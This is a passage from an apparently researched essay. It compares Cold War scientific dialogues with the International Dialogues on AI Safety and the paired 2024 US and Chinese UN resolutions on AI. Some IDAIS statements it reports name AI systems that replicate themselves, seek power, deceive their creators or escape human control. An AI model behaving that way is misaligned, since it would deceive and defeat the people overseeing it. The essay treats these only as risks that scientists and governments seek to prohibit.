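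The 1986 seismic project left firmer evidence because its participants had something to measure. That May, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the group wanted to demonstrate that "verification is not an obstacle" to a ban or moratorium on testing.

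The partners had therefore chosen the conclusion they hoped to reach, and it suited Moscow. The Soviet Union was then observing its own test moratorium, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*, while the Reagan administration went on testing. The newspaper also noted that the Soviet government directed the academy. The leadership's decision of 9 July, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), supports this point, because in it the leadership backed the agreement and told the academy to assemble a team. On the same day, researchers from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

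The agreement was reciprocal. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that Soviet scientists planned to install equipment in Nevada. The instruments would also produce the same readings whoever had wanted them there, although an American critic could fairly say that a private group had helped the Soviet government make its case. In September 1987, Americans and Soviets jointly set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site to test how well the stations could detect them.

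In their Russian history of the Soviet-American project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that the demonstration restarted stalled negotiations on testing and showed that American charges of Soviet cheating on the size of tests were mistaken. The project plausibly helped, although Gorbachev already wanted a ban and might have opened his test sites to inspectors without the project. It also addressed the kind of complaint Cai makes about AI, that one side writes the standards while the other submits to inspection.

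### An American director and a Soviet chairman

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, combined joint ownership with a neutral location. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces the institute to a 1966 American policy that grew directly out of containment. The White House apparently hoped that more contact with the Soviet bloc would speed the "mellowing" of Soviet power or make its collapse safer.

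Soviet officials would have been right to suspect a hidden American motive. McGeorge Bundy, the first American negotiator, left the policy out of the report he circulated on his early talks. But when the institute opened in 1972, the New York Times reported that American officials privately hoped it would help liberalise the communist states. The Soviets took part anyway because they wanted to learn Western methods for managing large enterprises and had secured enough control to block anything they disliked.

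Bundy's counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the Soviet premier's son-in-law. In 1969 they agreed orally that the director would be American and the council's chairman Soviet. The voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto, and Washington and Moscow were each to pay a third of the budget. Solly Zuckerman, Britain's chief scientific adviser, formally chaired the planning, but Gvishiani wanted the two superpowers to keep implicit control. Austria became the host largely because its site cost less than the French alternative. It provided buildings and tax privileges but gained no special power over the research.

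The Soviets wanted to study methods, while Western members wanted to apply them to real problems, so the programme included both. Howard Raiffa, the first director, collected suggestions in the members' capitals and found that none had universal support, so he put together a set of projects that included something each member wanted. He favoured long-range questions because governments were less likely to interfere with them.

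The negotiators had agreed early to leave out military strategy. In 1974 the council also rejected a summer exercise on the Law of the Sea negotiations as too political. The founders disagreed about global modelling, which forecasts population and resources worldwide, so the institute held conferences to review other people's models and built none itself. Mutual vetoes kept the partners together but excluded some of the disputes its members most needed to discuss.

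Much of the institute's independence came from practical arrangements. The director had the final say over hiring, though at first he had to choose Soviet researchers from lists that Moscow supplied. A Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow, also had to countersign every cheque. Raiffa got round this with a discretionary fund that the Ford Foundation provided and the council then replenished. Eastern members and Japan wanted to approve publications in advance but settled for a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own.

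The Reagan administration withdrew American government funding in 1982. It complained of poor research, Soviet abuse of the institute and a lack of reciprocity, and it wanted to protest martial law in Poland. In 1981, a British magazine had accused the institute's Soviet secretary of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it and resigned. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who knew the institute, called the idea that it sheltered spies "laughable". McDonald leaves the matter open, since people who knew the classified record disagreed.

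Because the members were scientific bodies and not governments, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences could take over the American membership in January 1983. It raised $1.15 million that year, 57% of what it owed. Britain's Royal Society left. Senior Soviet officials decided to leave too, but Gvishiani and his superior persuaded Yuri Andropov, soon to be the Soviet leader, to stay. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million for 1983, the same as its dues for 1982. The White House renewed its support at the end of the decade. McDonald, who worked at the institute, considers it a success as a bridge and as a research centre, but finds little evidence that the understanding people gained there systematically reached policymakers.

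### Pugwash and the charge of speaking for Moscow

Neither superpower convened the Pugwash Conferences. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto on nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed. Two years later, scientists associated with Russell organised the first conference in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and a standing committee in London ran the later ones. Pugwash was not a fully neutral host because its founders were mostly Western, though Soviet scientists soon joined the committee. It is still the closest Cold War case of a third party taking the initiative.

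The organisers could choose the topics but couldn't freely choose their Soviet guests. In his chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (edited by Kraft and Sachse, 2020), Fabian Lüscher shows that the Communist Party's leadership approved the four-man Soviet delegation in 1957. One of the four, officially a translator, was monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Within weeks, on the party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement praising Pugwash and backing Moscow's latest proposal, a halt to nuclear tests without inspections.

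American anti-communists concluded that Pugwash was a Soviet instrument. In 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd, published a staff analysis that portrayed the American participants as unwitting dupes. The analysis also attacked the conferences' connection with Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist who had paid for the first one and openly admired the Soviet Union. The subcommittee returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964). Having an independent organiser did little to protect Pugwash from criticism of its guests and patron.

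Historians don't deny that the party controlled the delegation. Lüscher argues that the Soviet scientists were loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues. Their leader, Aleksandr Topchiev, told his superiors that scientists from rival systems could find "a common language", which helped him justify further meetings. Paul Rubinson, writing in the same volume, points out that Dodd's evidence came only from friendly coverage in left-wing publications. He adds that in 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether Washington planned to plant official views at a Pugwash meeting, so Western governments were also tempted to use Pugwash.

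Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* points out that no independent peace movement could influence Soviet policy, but scientists in favour with the party's leader sometimes could. Soviet delegates got a hearing in Moscow because of the same ties that made Washington suspicious of them.

It is hard to say how often these arrangements worked. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) cite research by Matthew Evangelista that gives Pugwash a role in the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They also warn that Pugwash's informal methods make its influence hard to assess.

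### Comparing control and results

| Dialogue | Topics | Participants | Text and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China academy talks | Americans began, then both sides brought papers | Each side chose its own | No joint text; separate staffs |
| Dartmouth | Grew partly out of joint discussion | Organisers on each side | No public statement; an American foundation administered |
| Seismic project | Fixed by a written agreement | American researchers and a Soviet academy team | Signed agreement; shared fieldwork |
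| Vienna institute | American director, under a council with mutual vetoes | Director, at first using Soviet lists | Authors' own reports; one international staff |
| Pugwash | Independent organisers | Organisers invited, but the party approved Soviet names | Conference statements; London committee |
| Climate panel, Working Group I | Governments and paired co-chairs | Governments nominated scientists | Governments approved summaries; staff mostly in the West |

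The jointly owned dialogues have the better record of keeping rivals working on sensitive subjects, but the comparison is weak. The treaty limiting missile defences illustrates this weakness. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists argued that missile defences would fail against a determined enemy and speed up the arms race. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

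Panofsky credited the change to a joint study group that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran with Soviet scientists. According to the group's records, described in the Academy's *RG XXI-B*, efforts to organise it began in 1961. But Millionshchikov also headed the Soviet Pugwash group, as a review for the historians' forum ISSF notes. The same people made the same argument through both a jointly owned channel and an independent one, so we can't tell from the treaty which design worked better.

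No one assigned these designs at random, either. Governments and scientists tended to choose joint ownership where they already expected to get along, and historians write about dialogues that lasted long enough to leave records. Several successes also came when leaders wanted better relations. McDonald thinks the friendly 1967 summit between President Johnson and Premier Kosygin greatly helped the Vienna institute early on. A Chinese or American leader determined to avoid any limit on AI might have defeated all six arrangements.

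The main difference for AI is that companies do most of the dangerous work. Zhu Guangya helped run China's state-owned nuclear weapons programme, whose tests the treaty would stop. Firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the leading American AI models, and Chinese companies train most of China's. A professor from each country could share control of an agenda and still be unable to delay a training run. Their governments would still have to persuade or compel the companies, which, unlike a nuclear weapons laboratory, have customers and investors.

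## How jointly owned are the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, are the fullest attempt so far to have Chinese and Western scientists share an agenda on AI risk. Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio convened the first one in October 2023 with two other computer scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Four more have followed. Joint ownership is strongest among the conveners, who are evenly split between China and the West. People working in China also supplied half the signatures at the two meetings held there. Joint ownership is weakest in the secretariat, because an American nonprofit does the staff work. Outsiders can't see who drafts the statements.

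### Five meetings

The first dialogue ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, lists only Western partners: CHAI, the Ditchley Foundation, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI's staff write that they "organized and facilitated" the event. According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, more than 20 experts came and some signed a joint statement.

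The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines, but did not say what those lines should be.

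The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its host was the Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, which has run or co-hosted every dialogue since. The series now had a Chinese partner, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (FAR.AI, 2024) reports that the signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The ban would also cover systems that enabled cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction. On the second day the scientists took this proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI.

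In September 2024 the group met in Venice, with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, as its partner, and worked on enforcing the Beijing red lines. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describes the resulting proposals. National AI safety authorities would agree on how to prepare for emergencies. Before deploying a model whose capabilities passed set thresholds, developers would have to make a strong case that it was safe. The signatories also wanted research into how states could check each other's safety claims.

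The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, had two Chinese partners, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. According to the series' own website, the main subject was AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. The signatories asked for mandatory safety testing and red lines that countries could verify with the help of an international body.

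The Safe AI Forum held the fifth IDAIS dialogue, on misuse, in partnership with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. In the statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in Chinese and English in May, the signatories predicted that groups or individuals with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked states, "the US and China in particular", to treat this and the biological misuse of AI as a common threat. They also wanted a legal agreement under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger testing and a delayed release.

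The signatories of the first four statements break down as follows, counted from the IDAIS lists by where each person worked.

| Meeting | China | Singapore | The West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| Venice, 2024 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 0 | 17 |

Another version of the IDAIS list adds Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song at Venice, which would make the count there 12 to 19. Either way, people working in China made up a larger share of the signatories at the two meetings in China (28 of 56, or half) than at Ditchley and Venice (15 of 50, or 30%).

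### Who controls the agenda

The organisers don't publish who proposed each topic. The sequence looks like the work of a group building on its own conclusions, since the red lines recurred from Ditchley through the next three meetings. But the staff had set the scope before anyone arrived. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes the organisation's purpose as global coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks". A Chinese participant can shape the discussion of extreme risk but might find it harder to get chip controls onto the programme. The London priorities don't mention them. The Chinese conveners may have wanted this limit, just as the founders of the Vienna institute chose to leave out military strategy.

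Some of the requests would burden China more. At Ditchley the signatories wanted registration to cover open-source copies, and in London they thought delays especially important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. The Venice statement, as printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, includes the idea of "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". A Chinese exporter could read that as a trade barrier. On Kydd's reasoning, Yao's support for such measures should be persuasive in Beijing because they would burden Chinese companies.

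The London participants also asked each leading AI country to build its own capacity to evaluate models, rather than proposing that foreign inspectors do it. This suits Beijing because it avoids the intrusive audits that Cai warns about. It leaves the harder problem of how Washington and Beijing would come to trust each other's evaluations to the verification research that the Venice group had requested.

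The table suggests that Chinese institutions had real influence over invitations when they were partners. Some of that may be legal necessity. Since 2017 China has required foreign nonprofits without a registered office there to work with a Chinese partner on temporary activities, so the Safe AI Forum may have needed one in Beijing and Shanghai anyway. The count of Western signatories also includes the organisers, with four Safe AI Forum staff at Venice and three at Shanghai. Without them, the Shanghai list would have 15 names from China and 14 from the West.

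American policy may also have affected who signed. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed in Beijing, and its chief scientist signed in Venice. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 and added BAAI, the partner in the Beijing dialogue, two months later. BAAI's chairman, director and founding chairman had all signed in Beijing, but nobody from BAAI or Zhipu signed in Shanghai that July. This could be a coincidence, since the new partners were in Shanghai and naturally brought their own people. The Entity List restricts exports and doesn't forbid conversation, but an American nonprofit still has to consider American law when it chooses partners. A Chinese official who noticed the missing names could easily attribute them to the listings.

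Joint ownership is hardest to judge in the drafting of the statements. Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, says in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) that the assembled scientists and governance experts wrote the text over three days. Tsinghua AIR labels the English texts of the Ditchley and London statements as the originals, and the Chinese text from London as the official translation. English is the usual language of computer science, and both Chinese conveners had long careers in the United States, so the English originals alone don't show that Westerners wrote the drafts.

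The differences between the two London texts suggest that someone translated a finished document. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The English definition of non-state actors covers non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacker working under contract to an intelligence service would fit the first but not the second. The English version refers to "domestic" capacity to evaluate models, while the Chinese uses *zizhu*, a word Beijing uses for technology free of foreign control. *Zizhu* could be a translator's sensible choice for a Chinese reader. The wrong numbers are presumably a mistake that line-by-line negotiation in both languages would probably have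 caught.

### An American secretariat

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the Ditchley meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum is now an independent nonprofit under American law. FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the dialogues, worth $450,000 in total.

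Some of the staff know China well. Saad Siddiqui, a policy researcher, has a master's degree from Tsinghua, according to his FAR.AI profile. *Safe AI Forum*, a page from the research training programme MATS, links another researcher, Yawen Duan, to Concordia AI in Beijing. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and others. That suggests the Chinese conveners have access to the staff between meetings, though Tsinghua described the visit as an academic exchange and didn't mention planning.

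IDAIS has had Chinese partners for particular meetings, but they changed from one city to the next, while the Safe AI Forum stayed. By contrast, the Chinese side of Panofsky's arms-control talks had its own standing group by 1991. The Safe AI Forum has also supplied some of the Chinese-language news about IDAIS. When Tsinghua AIR reported the Venice meeting in 2024, it reprinted a post from the forum's WeChat account.

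Nothing suggests that Heide takes instructions from the American government, but officials could still be suspicious about motive. An official who wonders whether a draft came from California can learn that the secretariat started inside a Californian nonprofit, and there is no Chinese equivalent to ask.

### What reached the Chinese government

The organisers have given little evidence for their claims about how governments received the dialogues. After the Beijing meeting, FAR.AI reported that Chinese officials had "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, without naming or quoting any. After Venice, Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' results as a credible reference for their policies and regulations. He may well know, but he is a convener of the dialogues and gave no example.

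Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) confirms one meeting, on 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue on losing control of AI. The city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo and was once president of Tsinghua, received Geoffrey Hinton and other experts. The city presented the guests as experts attending the World AI Conference, which opened two days later, so the meeting can't be credited to the dialogue alone. TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, mentioned the meeting immediately after reporting that Hinton had signed the statement.

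Individuals attended the dialogues and signed their statements, but the Chinese state did neither. Several passages in Chinese documents seem to echo the dialogues, which would be a stronger form of uptake, but most of these links are less convincing on close reading.

"Public good" is the easiest to dismiss. The Venice signatories called AI *safety* a global public good. According to a summary in Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Premier Li Qiang spoke in July 2025 about treating AI itself as a public good. Li was talking about giving everyone access to the technology, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that some of it should be held back.

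Emergency preparation is a better candidate. Seven months after Venice, Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Venice group had asked for similar arrangements between countries. But emergency plans are a routine part of Chinese regulation, and Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo that day, signed none of the first four statements. In a July 2026 speech printed by People's Daily (2026), Xi asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think, but he could easily have raised that question without a scientists' statement.

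The clearest repetition of the dialogues' ideas came from institutions already taking part. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, with red lines that no system should cross and yellow lines as early warnings. A researcher from the laboratory had signed the statement from the Venice dialogue, which dealt mainly with enforcing red lines. The repetition carries some weight because the laboratory is state-backed, though it is not a regulator.

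The industry's safety commitments came closer to government. On 26 July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry, led the release of a new version of the commitments that Chinese companies had made the previous December. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported two additions, on guarding against frontier AI risks and on international safety cooperation. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, two senior CAICT staff who also held posts in the industry alliance behind the commitments, had just signed the Shanghai statement. The dialogue had ended only the day before, so its statement can't have led to the new text. The earlier dialogues might have influenced it, or CAICT might have joined the dialogue because it was already working on frontier risk.

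The release took place at a session run by the China AI Safety and Development Association, the most substantial institution connected with the dialogues. This network of Chinese research bodies made its public debut around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its leading figures included Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who studies AI governance. All three had signed the dialogues' statement in Venice five months earlier. The Venice programme had included safety institutes, and the signatories had called on states to encourage them, according to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024).

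It is well documented that some of the same people took part in the dialogues and founded the association, but not that the dialogues led them to found it. Beijing had its own reason to want a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, since Britain and the United States had announced theirs in 2023 and several governments formed a network of such institutes in 2024 without China. The dialogues may have helped the founders make their case, or may only have given them foreign partners once they had succeeded. At the July 2025 session, the association brought together Yao, Bengio and Hinton, and the head of a centre under China's main economic planning agency gave a speech. By then, Chinese hosts were putting frontier risk on their own programme with officials present, which may matter more for control of the agenda than another jointly signed statement.

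No public evidence links the dialogues to a decision that required China to give something up, as restricting the release of open-weight models would. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2026 speech, one contributor noted media reports that China might limit access to its open-source models, but couldn't tell whether the motive was concern about alignment or fear of technology leaking abroad. If China does impose such limits, they will resemble what the London group asked for, but that will be little evidence that the dialogues influenced the decision.

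### Whom the conveners can persuade

Yao is the convener with the best claim to be heard in Beijing, because officials there would struggle to see what he would gain from holding Chinese AI back. He made his career in the United States and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. He later gave up his American citizenship to become a Chinese citizen. His undergraduate programme at Tsinghua trained the founders of Megvii, a facial recognition company that the US government put on its Entity List in 2019.

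In June 2024, three months after the Beijing dialogue, Xi replied publicly to a letter from Yao, who had been teaching in China for 20 years. Xi praised his patriotism and asked him to keep training talent and to contribute to China's scientific self-reliance. The published reply shouldn't be read as an endorsement of AI safety, because it is about education and research, not the danger of AI, and if anything Xi was asking for faster progress. His praise protects Yao against the charge of serving foreigners, but it doesn't require any ministry to adopt Yao's views on red lines.

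Yao makes the case for safety to both Chinese and foreign audiences. In Jin (2025), *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, an interview with the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, he argued that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is better placed to reach business. The Beijing list included Zhipu's chief executive and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. But none of the first four lists includes anyone identified as working for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent, all of which train leading models.

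Fu Ying reaches a different audience, the foreign policy establishment, and has publicly disagreed with Bengio. On a panel in Paris just before the February 2025 summit, the BBC reported, she thanked him for the international AI safety report he had led, but said it was so long, at roughly 400 pages, that she hadn't finished the Chinese translation. She defended open-source AI as a way to make systems safer. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse it, though he acknowledged that outsiders could check DeepSeek's openly released model for problems more easily than ChatGPT.

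This probably helped joint ownership, though some observers treated it as a clash. Five months later both signed the Shanghai statement. By then a wary official had seen that Fu Ying was willing to tease her co-signatory in front of foreigners, which gave her signature some of the weight that Zhu Guangya's involvement had carried in the arms-control talks.

Several of the Chinese participants, though, believed in the risks before they came, so their signatures aren't evidence that the dialogues changed anyone's mind. Zhang and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a governance scholar, co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The preprint appeared within a week of the Ditchley meeting, and *Science* published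 the final version in May 2024, when the University of Oxford (2024) publicised it. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell also sit on the steering committee behind Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026).

The IDAIS signatory lists offer partial evidence. Twenty-five people working in China signed at least one of the first four statements, and 21 of them had not signed at Ditchley. Eight signed for the first time in Shanghai. Of these, Gao had already co-written the *Science* paper, Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, and two others worked at the partner institutions. The prior commitment of the other four is less obvious: the two from CAICT, an academic from Fudan University, and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. The group is growing slowly, mostly through people whom existing members would know.

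Another answer to the objection is that the dialogues can help participants persuade people outside the room. A Chinese scientist who is already convinced can show sceptical colleagues at home a jointly written text and tell them that foreign rivals accepted the same limits. It is unknown whether Yao or Xue has persuaded a sceptical ministry this way, because such arguments take place in private. The CAICT signatures are the best public hint that the case has reached at least people close to the industry ministry.

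The Western conveners have scientific authority but no comparable link to the US government. Bengio is Canadian and has influence through bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, on which he sits. Russell, who is British-born, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and has testified before the US Senate. Neither has held US government office. The Venice and Shanghai meetings included Dan Baer, a former American ambassador, but the Chinese government would have reason to question whether a promise made at an IDAIS meeting could bind anyone in the White House.

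Western participants also risk being suspected at home of helping China by slowing American companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes. He didn't mention scientists' dialogues, but his argument could easily be extended to them. Joint public appearances could attract the same suspicion. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes an April 2026 meeting, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, at which Xue and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, both IDAIS signatories, spoke about existential risk.

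They can answer that the statements would bind Chinese developers too, and that some of the Western signatories are clearly not friends of Beijing. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, had co-written a strategy paper four months earlier that proposed tighter control of AI chips and threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Sam Bowman, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, works for Anthropic, whose chief executive wants stricter chip controls on China. Their signatures help protect the dialogues from suspicion in Washington, but a suspicious reader in Beijing could take them as proof that the dialogues include people who want to contain China.

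The secretariat presents the same conflict. Moving half of the staff work to a Chinese institution would give Beijing better reason to believe that the agenda is shared, but American critics could cite that institution's role as a reason to distrust the dialogues. The institution would very possibly be on the US Entity List.

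## What did the paired UN resolutions of 2024 prove?

Nobody who signs an IDAIS statement can commit a government, but in 2024 the American and Chinese governments themselves backed each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. China co-sponsored the resolution the United States proposed in March, and the United States co-sponsored the one China proposed in July. Each government wrote its own text, and neither text required anyone to give anything up, so the pair only resembles co-convening between states.

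### How a state lends its name

A draft resolution begins with one state or a small group, the main sponsors. According to the United Nations' *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals*, these sponsors usually negotiate the text with other delegations before submitting it. Meanwhile, they can open the draft for co-sponsorship on an internal website, where other delegations add their countries' names. The UN prints the names collected by the day of submission at the top of the draft. Delegations can still join until adoption, even by pressing a button at their seats in the hall, and the UN lists these later co-sponsors separately. After adoption, nobody can add or remove a name.

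The main sponsor therefore chooses the subject and controls the draft. Co-sponsors are listed the same way whether they argued over every clause or first read the text on the day they signed on.

The General Assembly adopts a draft by consensus if no delegation asks for a vote and none objects when the president proposes adoption. A government can dislike a text, decline to sponsor it and still let it through, so consensus can hide reservations. When the Assembly adopted the American text, Mexico wanted to explain its position, but the president had already moved on to a resolution about peace and refused to go back. The official record of the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024) includes Mexico's protest but not what it had wanted to say about AI.

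Co-sponsoring a resolution shows more support than staying silent, but it requires little of a government. Seabra and Mesquita (2022), in *Beyond roll-call voting*, tracked who sponsored 2,518 draft texts between 2009 and 2019. The average member sponsored about 870 of them, roughly a third, and states asked to have their names removed only 31 times. Seabra and Mesquita write that a government may sponsor a resolution because it wants the text to have an effect, or because it wants to build or display a relationship with the other sponsors. Because the General Assembly can't enforce its resolutions, the second reason is often enough. Some governments have supported resolutions against the death penalty while continuing to use it at home.

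However, rivals do withhold co-sponsorship. Iran joined only 10 of the 2,518 drafts after the United States had already sponsored them. China's co-sponsorship of an American draft is therefore some evidence about relations between the two governments, but weak evidence about what China thinks of the content.

Seabra and Mesquita also offer a way to measure how much a draft matters to each sponsor. An original sponsor scores 3 and one that joins at the last opportunity scores 1. They divide the score by the final number of sponsors and multiply by 100, so a state that sponsors a draft alone scores 300. The United States scores about 2.4 for its own AI resolution, which had 123 co-sponsors, and China scores about 0.8. For the Chinese resolution, which had about 140 co-sponsors, China scores 2.1 and the United States 0.7. The formula gives low scores to drafts with many sponsors, and both governments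 were trying to attract co-sponsors. But it does distinguish between writing a resolution and joining one late.

### The American text

American diplomats spent three months negotiating their resolution. Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024) reports more than 40 hours of sessions and quotes an anonymous senior official who described "lots of heated conversations" with Russia, China and others. The official said the Americans had generally included most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested.

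The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors, including the United States but not China. On 21 March, just before the General Assembly adopted the resolution, a UN official read out about 70 more, including China. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) later described China as having joined "at the last minute". The timing doesn't prove that China was reluctant, because India, Norway, Poland and Switzerland were on the same late list.

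China, Russia and Cuba had all won most of the edits they wanted, and all three let the resolution pass without a vote, but only China's name appears on either list. China could have stayed silent, as Russia and Cuba did, without losing anything, so it apparently wanted to be seen supporting an American text on AI safety. This is the best evidence in this episode that reciprocity mattered.

China had little to fear from the resolution. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), lists risks including discrimination, damage to privacy, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". States should encourage companies to test AI systems before deployment and to let outsiders report faults afterwards, but only "where appropriate" and in line with each state's own priorities. The resolution sets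 no limits on training runs or the release of models.

It also includes a sentence that almost seems to address the containment suspicion. The standard of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is supposed to "promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access", particularly for developing countries. A Chinese official worried that safety rules would be used to slow development could cite that line. The public draft doesn't identify who proposed each phrase, so it is unclear whether a Chinese diplomat asked for this one.

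The text supports technology transfer to developing countries, but only "on mutually agreed terms". Before the adoption, the American representative said her country understood this to mean that transfers would be voluntary. China could say that the United States had endorsed technology transfer, while the United States had publicly stated that it could refuse any particular transfer.

### The Chinese text

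China held four rounds of consultations and separate bilateral talks on its own draft, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The version of 25 June had 28 sponsors, none of them Western. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were initial sponsors of both resolutions. The draft had more than 140 co-sponsors by 1 July, when the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Zhang's report for the state-run China Daily, *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (2024), called the United States a "last-minute addition".

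Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) contains the full draft. The draft covers capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and money to use AI.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Testing before deployment, reporting of faults, labels for AI-generated content | "Potential risks and challenges" in general, with measures against bias |
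| Access to technology | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms", with funding and training | The same phrase, with voluntary joint laboratories and training centres |
| Business environment | An "enabling ecosystem" for innovation and entrepreneurship | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Open-source AI | Research on its role in closing the gap between countries | Benefits and risks, "among other methods and business models" |
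| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The Chinese text borrows heavily from the American one. It reaffirms the March resolution by name and repeats, almost word for word, the American definition of a safe, secure and trustworthy system, including its reference to human rights. It protects intellectual property and notes the risks of open models as well as their benefits. This would have made it easier for Washington to sign.

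China seems to have been willing to leave parts of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative out of the resolution. The resolution doesn't repeat the Initiative's attacks on exclusive groups and coercive measures. Instead, it expresses concern about "actions inconsistent with international law", a phrase the United States could accept because it considers its export controls lawful. It also omits the Initiative's call for a new institution, and looks forward to the report of a UN advisory body that was still considering the question.

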